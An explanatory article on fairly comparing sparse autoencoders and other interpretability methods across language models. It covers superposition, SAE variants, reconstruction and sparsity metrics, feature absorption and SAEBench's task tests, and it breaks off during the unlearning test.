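# How to compare interpretability methods fairly across models

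## What is being compared when two interpretability methods are compared?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Its methods turn the numbers a network computes between input and output into units a person can describe, such as one that responds to Arabic script or one that responds to DNA sequences. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which now exist in many variants, and researchers regularly report that a new variant beats the earlier ones. Researchers also claim that one network is easier to understand than another. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know what these methods work on, how they work and where they go wrong.

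### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors hold everything the subject model (the network under study) has computed about the token, such as that it is French or that it closes a quotation.

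An activation can be read one number at a time, and in some parts of a network each number is the output of a single artificial neuron. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this is rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

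The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the model stores more features than that space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low while features are sparse, meaning that only a few occur in any one input.

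Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference in a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1.

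These experiments show that superposition can happen. It is less certain how much superposition explains about large models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, the task is to find that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns it from example activations, without labels for the features. The SAE is a small separate network, and training it does not change the subject model. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

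1. The encoder computes one number for each of its units, the latents: f = ReLU(Ex + b). Each row of the matrix E takes a reading of x along one direction, the bias b shifts the reading up or down, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero.
2. The output f is the sparse code, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. The average count of non-zero entries is the L0.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code: x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value, adds up the results, and adds a constant c. The columns of D together make up the dictionary.
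4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the values in the code (the L1 norm), weighted by λ. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose an SAE has learned the pentagon's five directions, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and uses them in both encoder and decoder, with c = 0. If the first two features are present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) + (0.31, 0.95) = (1.31, 0.95). The five readings are 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62 and −0.50. A bias of −0.31 lowers them to 1, 1, −0.81, −1.93 and −0.81, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The decoder adds the first two directions and recovers (1.31, 0.95) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

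When the first feature occurs alone, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Applying the same bias gives the code (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The SAE identifies the right feature but underestimates its strength by nearly a third, because the bias that removes interference also reduces the true signal.

The L1 penalty pushes in the same direction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with one latent, a true strength of 1 and λ = 1. The loss for an activation of f is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2, so the SAE that minimizes this loss outputs half the true strength. This error is called shrinkage, and several later SAE variants were designed largely to remove it.

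### The variants

The main kinds of SAE below differ in how they determine which latents are active, except for the last, which changes what the dictionary reconstructs.

- ReLU SAEs are the original form, with the encoder and L1 penalty described above.
- Gated SAEs, from the same paper as the shrinkage example, compute separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first computation.
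- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, zero every reading below it and leave readings above it untouched. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train them with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of on their size.
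- BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK budget to a whole batch of activations, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the count range from one latent to more than 80.
- Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed them so that the early latents would stay general.

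In the pentagon, replacing the bias with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would give exactly 1 for the feature that occurs alone, but it would overestimate each member of the pair at 1.31.

Transcoders and crosscoders are relatives of the SAE that change the target of the reconstruction. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP sublayer (a block of neurons) from its input, so it acts as a sparse substitute for that step of computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that transcoders differ from SAEs only in this training objective. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version that learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP sublayers together. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers, or from several models, and reconstructs all of them from one shared code. Reconstruction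 error therefore measures something different for each of these methods.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent may not match a feature one to one, and two failures come up again and again.

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Splitting can be harmless or even informative, as it was here, but it means that the number of features a method finds can only be interpreted relative to the size of the dictionary.

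Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", is active there instead, and its direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the second latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The second latent therefore carried the first-letter information, and someone reading only the first latent's description would not know to look there.

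This happens because of the loss function. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles, each of length 1. An SAE with one latent for each needs two active latents on the word "short", with values that sum to 2. An SAE that merges both directions into the "short" latent needs only one, with a value of 1.41 (the square root of 2). Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the merged version has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on real language models.

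Bussmann and colleagues argue in the Matryoshka paper that these distortions get worse as dictionaries grow, because extra latents give the SAE more ways to reduce the number that are active. If so, comparing a small dictionary of one kind with a large dictionary of another provides little evidence about how the kinds themselves differ.

### Three things that can vary

A score for a set of features depends on the extraction method, the subject model and the evaluation procedure. The extraction method turns activations into candidate features. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it includes the variant, dictionary size, sparsity and training data. The subject model is the network that produced the activations, at a particular layer. The evaluation procedure includes the test and its datasets, settings and random choices. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each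 test in a standard benchmark five times on the same SAE and got a spread of scores, so the evaluation procedure can change a score even when the features and model stay the same.

The terms "extraction method" and "subject model" are clearer than "architecture", which can refer to either. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Chanin audited, uses "architecture" for kinds of SAE, such as TopK or Gated. Gao and colleagues use it for the design of the language models they study, a series that shares the GPT-4 architecture. "The result holds across architectures" could mean that it holds for several SAE variants on one model or for one variant on several models, which are quite different findings.

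Published comparisons often vary more than one thing at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and concluded that differences in design assumptions, aims and experimental settings make it hard to say how effective SAEs are. In a smaller example, Bussmann and colleagues point out in the BatchTopK paper that an earlier evaluation ended up comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity levels. The sparsity of a JumpReLU SAE depends on a penalty weight, so setting it to a chosen level takes trial and error.

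### Two different questions

The easier question is which method is better on a given model, and most of the literature addresses it by holding the subject model fixed and varying the extraction method. The answer may differ on another model. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level Bussmann and colleagues tried, both in reconstruction and in how well the model still predicted text when it ran on the reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again reconstructed better, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest of three settings. Each result comes from a single layer.

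Asking which model's features are more interpretable means varying the subject model, but the result also depends on the extraction method, because we observe only the latents that the method produces from the model's activations. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. If a small and a large model are compared using SAEs of the same size, the large one will therefore tend to come out worse. Its features may be harder to understand, or it may have more of them than the dictionary can hold. Using a bigger dictionary for the large model removes the second explanation, but bigger dictionaries also produce more feature splitting and absorption.

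### No list of the true features

Both questions would be far easier to settle with a list of the features that a real language model uses, because one could count how many of them each method recovers. No such list exists, and there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They lean towards the third, which they admit is slightly circular, and advise against settling on a definition too early.

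So every score is indirect. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could serve as test loss does in ordinary machine learning. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features looked, so they used a mixture of inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often latents were active, and toy models. The training objective is not an adequate measure either. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every point in the space its own direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent. Such an SAE would get the best possible score on reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything.

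Indirect scores also differ in what they measure. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four things: whether a method recovers a known structure, whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active, whether the feature is part of the model's actual computation, and whether it is useful for some task. A latent for positive sentiment might predict a review's sentiment very well even though the model doesn't use that latent to classify the review.

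The first of the four can be checked directly only in synthetic data, where the researcher plants the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 planted features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. But researchers construct this kind of data as sparse sums of directions, and the SAE was supposed to help find out, among other things, whether a real language model's activations have that form.

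## What do reconstruction and sparsity scores measure, and can they be compared between models?

Without a list of true features, researchers usually start by measuring how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x and how few latents it uses, since neither measurement needs labels. The resulting percentages and counts work fairly well for comparing methods on one model. They are much less reliable for comparing different models, because most of the percentages have a denominator that depends on the subject model, and that denominator can differ far more than the quality of the dictionaries does.

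### Reconstruction error and its denominator

Mean squared error averages the squared distance between activation and reconstruction over many tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

It depends on the scale of the activations. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained SAEs on four language models with one to two billion parameters, whose median activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference in length is a millionfold difference in squared error, so raw MSE cannot rank such models. Researchers therefore divide it by something, and there are two common choices:

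- Normalised error = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x‖²
- Explained variance = 1 − mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. The fraction subtracted from 1 in the second formula is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

The two denominators differ by the squared length of x̄. Suppose that this squared length is 90, the variance around the mean is 10, and the MSE is 5. The normalised error is 5/100, or 5%, but the SAE leaves 5/10, or 50%, of the variance unexplained. An SAE that had learned only the constant x̄ would have a normalised error of only 10%, but it would explain none of the variance. In another model with a mean of zero, a variance of 100 and the same MSE, the normalised error is also 5%, but the SAE leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained.

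Researchers use both formulas, sometimes in the same paper. Ognev and colleagues train on the normalised error (computing the ratio for each token, then averaging) and report explained variance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports explained variance and a ratio of unsquared lengths. Its replacement layers all have a length ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. In the example with a mean of 90, the length ratio would be about 22% (the square root of 5%) if all tokens had the same length and error. The error of a single reconstruction can therefore be reported as 5%, 22% or 50%, depending on the formula.

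Even "explained variance" has more than one definition. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square, so an error that is identical on every token is not counted. For example, if the total variance is 10 and the mean squared error is 5, of which 3 comes from a constant offset, explained variance is 80% under this definition and 50% under the usual one.

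### When one direction holds most of the variance

Subtracting the mean does not help if a few tokens have enormous activations. Many language models produce these massive activations at certain positions, often the first token. Researchers connect them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

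FVU is a weighted average over directions. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU outside PC1

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 99.888%, which left 0.112% of the variance outside PC1. The SAE left 33% of that remainder unexplained, or about 0.04% of the total variance (0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004). This matches the reported explained variance of 99.96%.

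Models rank differently by total explained variance than by explained variance outside the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan report both scores for nine models, all with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times as wide as the model. Qwen-2.5-7B ranks first by total explained variance and last by explained variance outside PC1. Pythia-70M, a very small research model, moves from seventh to first.

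How much this affects a published score depends on how the activations were prepared, which readers may not notice. Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to length 1 before computing errors. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times total FVU in that normalised space, but 10.9 times in the original space. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, the median ratio was 98.8. Removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered it to about 1.03 at the layers tested. Dropping the first token is simpler but doesn't always work. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

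### Damage to the model's predictions

Squared error treats all directions alike, although some may strongly affect the subject model's output and others may not affect it at all. A second family of scores measures what happens when the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction instead of the original activation. The usual measure is cross-entropy (CE), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A rise of 0.2 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls to 82% of its original value.

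Many papers convert this damage to a percentage:

Loss recovered = 1 − (CE with reconstruction − CE of the intact model) ÷ (CE with ablation − CE of the intact model)

Ablation replaces the activation with either zeros (zero-ablation) or the mean x̄ (mean-ablation). Rajamanoharan and colleagues use zero-ablation in the Gated SAE paper, as do Karvonen and colleagues in SAEBench. Ognev and colleagues use mean-ablation.

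The denominator, the increase in loss from ablation, depends on the subject model. Suppose two SAEs each raise the loss by 0.2 nats. In one model, ablation raises the loss from 2.0 to 12.0, so the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/10 = 98%. In the other, ablation raises it from 2.5 to 6.5, so the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/4 = 95%. The second SAE appears to lose two and a half times as much as the first, even though both raise the loss by the same amount.

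Zero-ablation makes scores look especially good. Most SAEs read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, and the model predicts very badly when this is replaced with zeros. Even a very poor reconstruction can therefore score highly, as Gao and colleagues note. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet when its reconstructions were substituted into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to use this equivalent compute as the score, though calculating it requires knowing how the loss of comparable models falls with training compute.

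Mean-ablation is a stricter baseline because outputting the mean activation x̄ does not raise an SAE's score. For example, if the loss is 2 for the intact model, 12 under zero-ablation and 7 under mean-ablation, an SAE that always outputs x̄ recovers 50% of the loss relative to zero-ablation and 0% relative to mean-ablation. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline, and percentages with different baselines are not comparable.

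The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no ablation. It compares the intact model's probabilities p with the probabilities q that the model gives when it runs on the reconstruction:

KL = mean over positions of Σ p log(p/q), summed over all possible next tokens

KL divergence also picks up changes that cancel out in average cross-entropy. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the reconstruction raises the probability of the correct one from 0.5 to 0.6 at one position and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5 at another. Average cross-entropy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats.

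KL and the plain rise in loss are easier to compare between models than loss recovered, but they are averages per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. This hardly matters for Ognev and colleagues, whose four tokenizers produced between 364 and 374 tokens on average for the same passage. KL and the rise in loss also rank models differently from reconstruction error. Among Delisle and Tan's nine models, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest total explained variance but also the smallest rise in loss, 0.080 nats, which was almost the same as GPT-2's. Pythia-70M had the best reconstruction outside PC1 but the second-largest rise in loss, 0.176 nats.

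### Four models in three different orders

Ognev and colleagues trained SAEs separately for each of four models, as reference points for a dictionary shared by all four. These SAEs make a good test case. Each is a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active, trained on the same text at about 85% of the model's depth. These layers have no massive activations, so PC1 is not the problem here.

| Model | Explained variance (higher is better) | Loss recovered, mean-ablation (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
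|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.937 | 0.399 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 | 0.971 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.246 |

Gemma's SAE ranks first by explained variance, second by KL and third by loss recovered. Qwen's ranks first by both KL and loss recovered, which measure how well an SAE preserves its model's predictions. Llama's ranks last on all three. Some gaps are too small to support a ranking, such as OLMo's lead of 0.001 over Gemma in loss recovered. The gap of 0.030 between Gemma and Qwen in explained variance is more reliable, since retraining Qwen's SAE from another seed changed its score by only 0.001. So Gemma's SAE clearly has the best reconstruction, even though Qwen's best preserves its model's predictions.

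The order also depends on choices unrelated to the models, such as training length. After eight passes through the training data, Gemma's KL divergence was 0.423, much worse than OLMo's 0.309, but once training had levelled off, Gemma was slightly ahead. Comparing at equal training budgets and comparing at convergence both seem fair, yet here they rank the two models in opposite orders. Depth may matter as well. At roughly half depth, under an earlier training set-up, OLMo had the lowest explained variance (0.712), rather than Llama (0.782). A single column is not enough to conclude that Qwen's or Gemma's activations are easier to decompose.

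### Sparsity and the trade-off curve

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero entries in the code f(x):

L0 = mean of ‖f(x)‖₀

In practice there may be a cut-off: *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* counts only entries above a small threshold.

An SAE can nearly always improve its reconstruction by using more latents on each input, so a reconstruction score means little without its L0. Comparing two methods at a single L0 is not enough either, because their ranking can change with sparsity. Suppose method A explains 78% of the variance at an L0 of 32 and 88% at 128, while method B explains 80% and 86%. B is better at 32 and A is better at 128, but a paper that tested only one setting would miss the reversal. Researchers can avoid this by training each method at several sparsity levels and plotting reconstruction against L0. If one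 method's curve lies above the other's throughout, it is better at every level tested.

Plotting the curve takes some care because only methods like TopK set L0 directly. To compare Gated SAEs with the original ReLU kind, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of each kind with a range of penalty weights λ. They gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents because Gated SAEs need up to 50% more compute. The Gated curve was better at every site they tested in two language models, and Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. On some curves, fidelity fell in places as L0 rose, which they attributed to difficulties in training. A single point on such a curve could easily come from an unlucky training run.

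Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at a range of L0 values from 20 to 200, because many other benchmark scores also change with sparsity. They call the curve of reconstruction against sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, since a good tradeoff between the two does not guarantee meaningful latents.

L0 can also leave out some of the information a reconstruction uses. Delisle and Tan's proposed repair removes PC1 before training and adds it back afterwards, which gives the reconstruction one extra number per token that L0 doesn't count. To adjust for this, they reran the comparison with 63 latents in the repaired SAE and 64 in the standard one. The repaired SAE kept 68–80% of its gain in three models and 99.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of the improvement did not come from the extra number.

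### Dictionary size and model width

Within one model, a researcher can fix the dictionary size and vary L0, but it isn't clear what to fix when comparing models of different widths. In the comparison by Ognev and colleagues, activations have 2,048 dimensions in Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and 1,152 in Gemma. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, which is 28 per dimension for Gemma and 16 for the others. Each also has 128 active latents, equal to 11% of Gemma's width and 6% of the others'. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the width, so this difference may account for some of Gemma's lead in explained variance, though nobody has measured how much.

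Delisle and Tan scale the dictionary with the model, at four latents per dimension, but keep 64 latents active in every model. That is 8% of the width of GPT-2 and less than 2% of the width of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use the same set of dictionary sizes and L0 targets for most SAEs on Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Using equal dictionaries shows what the same number of latents can achieve in each model. Scaling the dictionary relies on the assumption that the number of features grows in proportion to width. It could grow faster or slower than that, as nobody knows how many features a model has.

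Dictionary size and L0 also partly substitute for each other. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, relative to always predicting the mean. With 131,072 latents and 32 active, the formula gives an error of 0.42. Raising the number of active latents to 128 lowers the error to 0.34, while keeping 32 active and making the dictionary eight times larger lowers it to 0.36. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across dictionary sizes because a larger dictionary can carry more information at the same L0.

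### Description length

That information can be counted. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit which latent it is, which takes log₂ D bits for a dictionary of D latents, and its strength, to a precision of B bits. An upper limit on the length of the message is therefore

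Description length ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

The measure penalizes the degenerate SAE described earlier, which has a latent for every possible activation and an L0 of 1. For GPT-2 reading 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, that dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its description length at 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. That is still longer than the ordinary SAE's 1,405 bits, so the measure still favors the ordinary SAE, as they argued. With the corrected figure, however,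 the degenerate SAE takes fewer bits than sending the activation directly. With an infinite dictionary, the description length would be infinite, while L0 would still be 1. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which is reasonable for an ordinary SAE but a large omission for this one.

Description length can also penalise needless feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, occur independently, each on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each feature, which gives an L0 of 0.2, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", which lowers L0 to 0.19. Splitting always looks better by L0. If one counts bits from how often each latent is active, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, the two latents need 0.94 bits per token and the three need 0.95, so splitting is slightly worse. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three latents need only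 0.69 bits and splitting is worthwhile.

They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had latents resembling small fragments. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for language models.

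Description length puts L0 and dictionary size on one scale, but the problem of width remains when comparing models. Each SAE in the comparison by Ognev and colleagues uses at most 128 × (7 + 15) = 2,816 bits per token, assuming the same 7-bit precision. That is 35% of the bits needed to send Gemma's activation directly, and 20% for the other three models. The method also requires equal reconstruction quality, so researchers still have to choose one of the scores above to define "equal".

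### Transcoders have a different target

For a transcoder, the target is the MLP output y instead of the input x, so explained variance becomes

1 − mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

For an SAE on the residual stream, variance explained is a percentage of the variance of the whole stream. For a transcoder, it is a percentage of the variance of one sublayer's output, so the two scores are not comparable.

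A fairer comparison gives both methods the same target. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) scores SAEs and transcoders on Pythia-160M against the same MLP output. The tasks still differ, because the SAE receives that output and compresses it, while the transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. The transcoder can still have the lower error. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests both on a model designed so that each MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. The transcoder's normalised error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its directions were closer to the known vectors. Ordinary MLPs are not designed this way, so the size of that advantage may not carry over to them.

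Many transcoders also have a skip connection, a learned linear map from x to the output: ŷ = Df + c + Wx. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowers FVU at a given L0. But L0 counts only the nonzero entries of f, so it leaves out the matrix W, which acts on every token. A skip transcoder and an SAE with the same L0 are therefore not equally sparse descriptions of the layer.

Scores based on the model's predictions also depend on which activations are replaced. McDougall and colleagues report that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raise the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU is about the same. This is probably because replacing the residual stream disturbs everything the model has computed so far, whereas an MLP output is a single addition to it. A transcoder replaces only an MLP output, so it would have this advantage over a residual-stream SAE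 regardless of the quality of its latents.

Even methods with the same target can rank differently on reconstruction and prediction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders reach lower KL divergence than SAEs on MLP outputs at similar FVU. It also compares transcoders with a simpler substitute, which keeps only the k most active neurons of the original MLP, with or without a learned linear correction. Transcoders had substantially higher KL divergence than every version of this pruned MLP, even though the uncorrected version had by far the worst FVU.

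## How does the standard benchmark test features on tasks?

An SAE can reconstruct activations closely while spreading a concept such as "nurse" over dozens of latents, and neither explained variance nor L0 would show it. Task tests use labelled examples to measure whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, or to remove it without disturbing other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues collected eight tests in SAEBench, which has become the standard benchmark for SAEs. Six are task tests. Of the other two, one measures loss recovered, described above, and the other uses a language model to judge how interpretable the latents are.

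### The benchmark and its SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements. The tests should cover many aspects of an SAE's behaviour, new tests should be easy to add, evaluating one SAE should take at most one to two hours, a single script should run everything, and repeated runs should give identical results. Evaluating an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for later SAEs. Chanin's repeated runs showed that identical results were harder to achieve.

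They also trained more than 200 SAEs that researchers can compare new designs with. There are seven kinds: ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and p-annealing, a ReLU variant whose penalty shifts during training from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. Each kind comes in three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six sparsity levels, with L0 targets from 20 to 640. One set was trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and the other on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a research model less than a tenth that size.

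All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain differences in scores within one subject model. But the largest dictionaries took about 16 times as much compute as the smallest.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal numbers. A k-sparse probe may use only k latents. To test for the concept "nurse":

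1. Take short biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset labelled by profession and gender. Use 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, each cut to 128 tokens.
2. Run every biography through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over the tokens.
3. Pick the k latents whose averages differ most between nurses and everyone else.
4. Train a logistic regression on those k numbers and measure its accuracy on the test biographies.

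High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent works almost like a "nurse" label, although the SAE never saw any labels. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets, which also cover languages, programming languages, news topics and product reviews. The same procedure applied to the raw numbers in the activation reached 65% on Gemma-2-2B, and all the SAEs clearly beat it. The SAEs did not differ much from one another, so the test gives little evidence about which kind is best. Chanin reports that a version added after publication uses 113 datasets.

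### RAVEL

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Huang and colleagues, tests whether latents can change one fact about something without changing related facts. In their example, the aim is to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

1. Choose cities and prompts for which the model normally gives correct answers about country, continent and language.
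2. Encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
3. Train a mask that marks each latent as "copy" or "keep". The training examples reward changing the country and preserving the other attributes in equal numbers.
4. Copy the marked values from Tokyo's code into Paris's code, decode the result, and insert it into the model.
5. On new examples, count how often the country changes (the cause score) and how often the other attributes stay the same (the isolation score). The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

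Copying nothing or copying everything scores about 0.5 on this average. Copying nothing gives a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, and copying everything roughly reverses them. A supervised method that learns its own directions from the labels reached 0.87. In Chanin's runs, a public Gemma-2-2B SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection scored 0.706, a little over halfway between 0.5 and 0.87.

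### Absorption

This test measures the failure described earlier, in which a latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent encodes the first letter instead.

1. For each letter, train a probe on the model's activations for single tokens. The probe's direction p stands in for the true direction of "starts with S".
2. Find the main latent for S by sparse probing. If a further latent raises the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03, treat it as a main latent too, so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption.
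3. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, work out what every latent contributes along p: its value times the overlap between its direction and p.
4. If the main latents supply less than the activation itself has along p, compute

Absorption = contribution of other latents ÷ (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the main latent contributes 0.25 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 0.75, absorption on that token is 0.75. The final score is the average over all tokens, where a token scores zero if the main latents contribute enough.

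The original absorption measure by Chanin and colleagues worked by switching latents off and checking the model's spelling. That stops working in late layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. The SAEBench version works at every layer and also detects partial absorption. But its published settings count all other latents that contribute positively, so accidental overlap between directions may inflate the score slightly.

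### Unlearning

The goal here is to make the model forget hazardous biology and nothing else. The procedure finds latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and selects the top 10 or 20. Whenever one of them is active, the procedure sets its value to a large negative number, such as −100, which pushes the activation away from that latent's direction.

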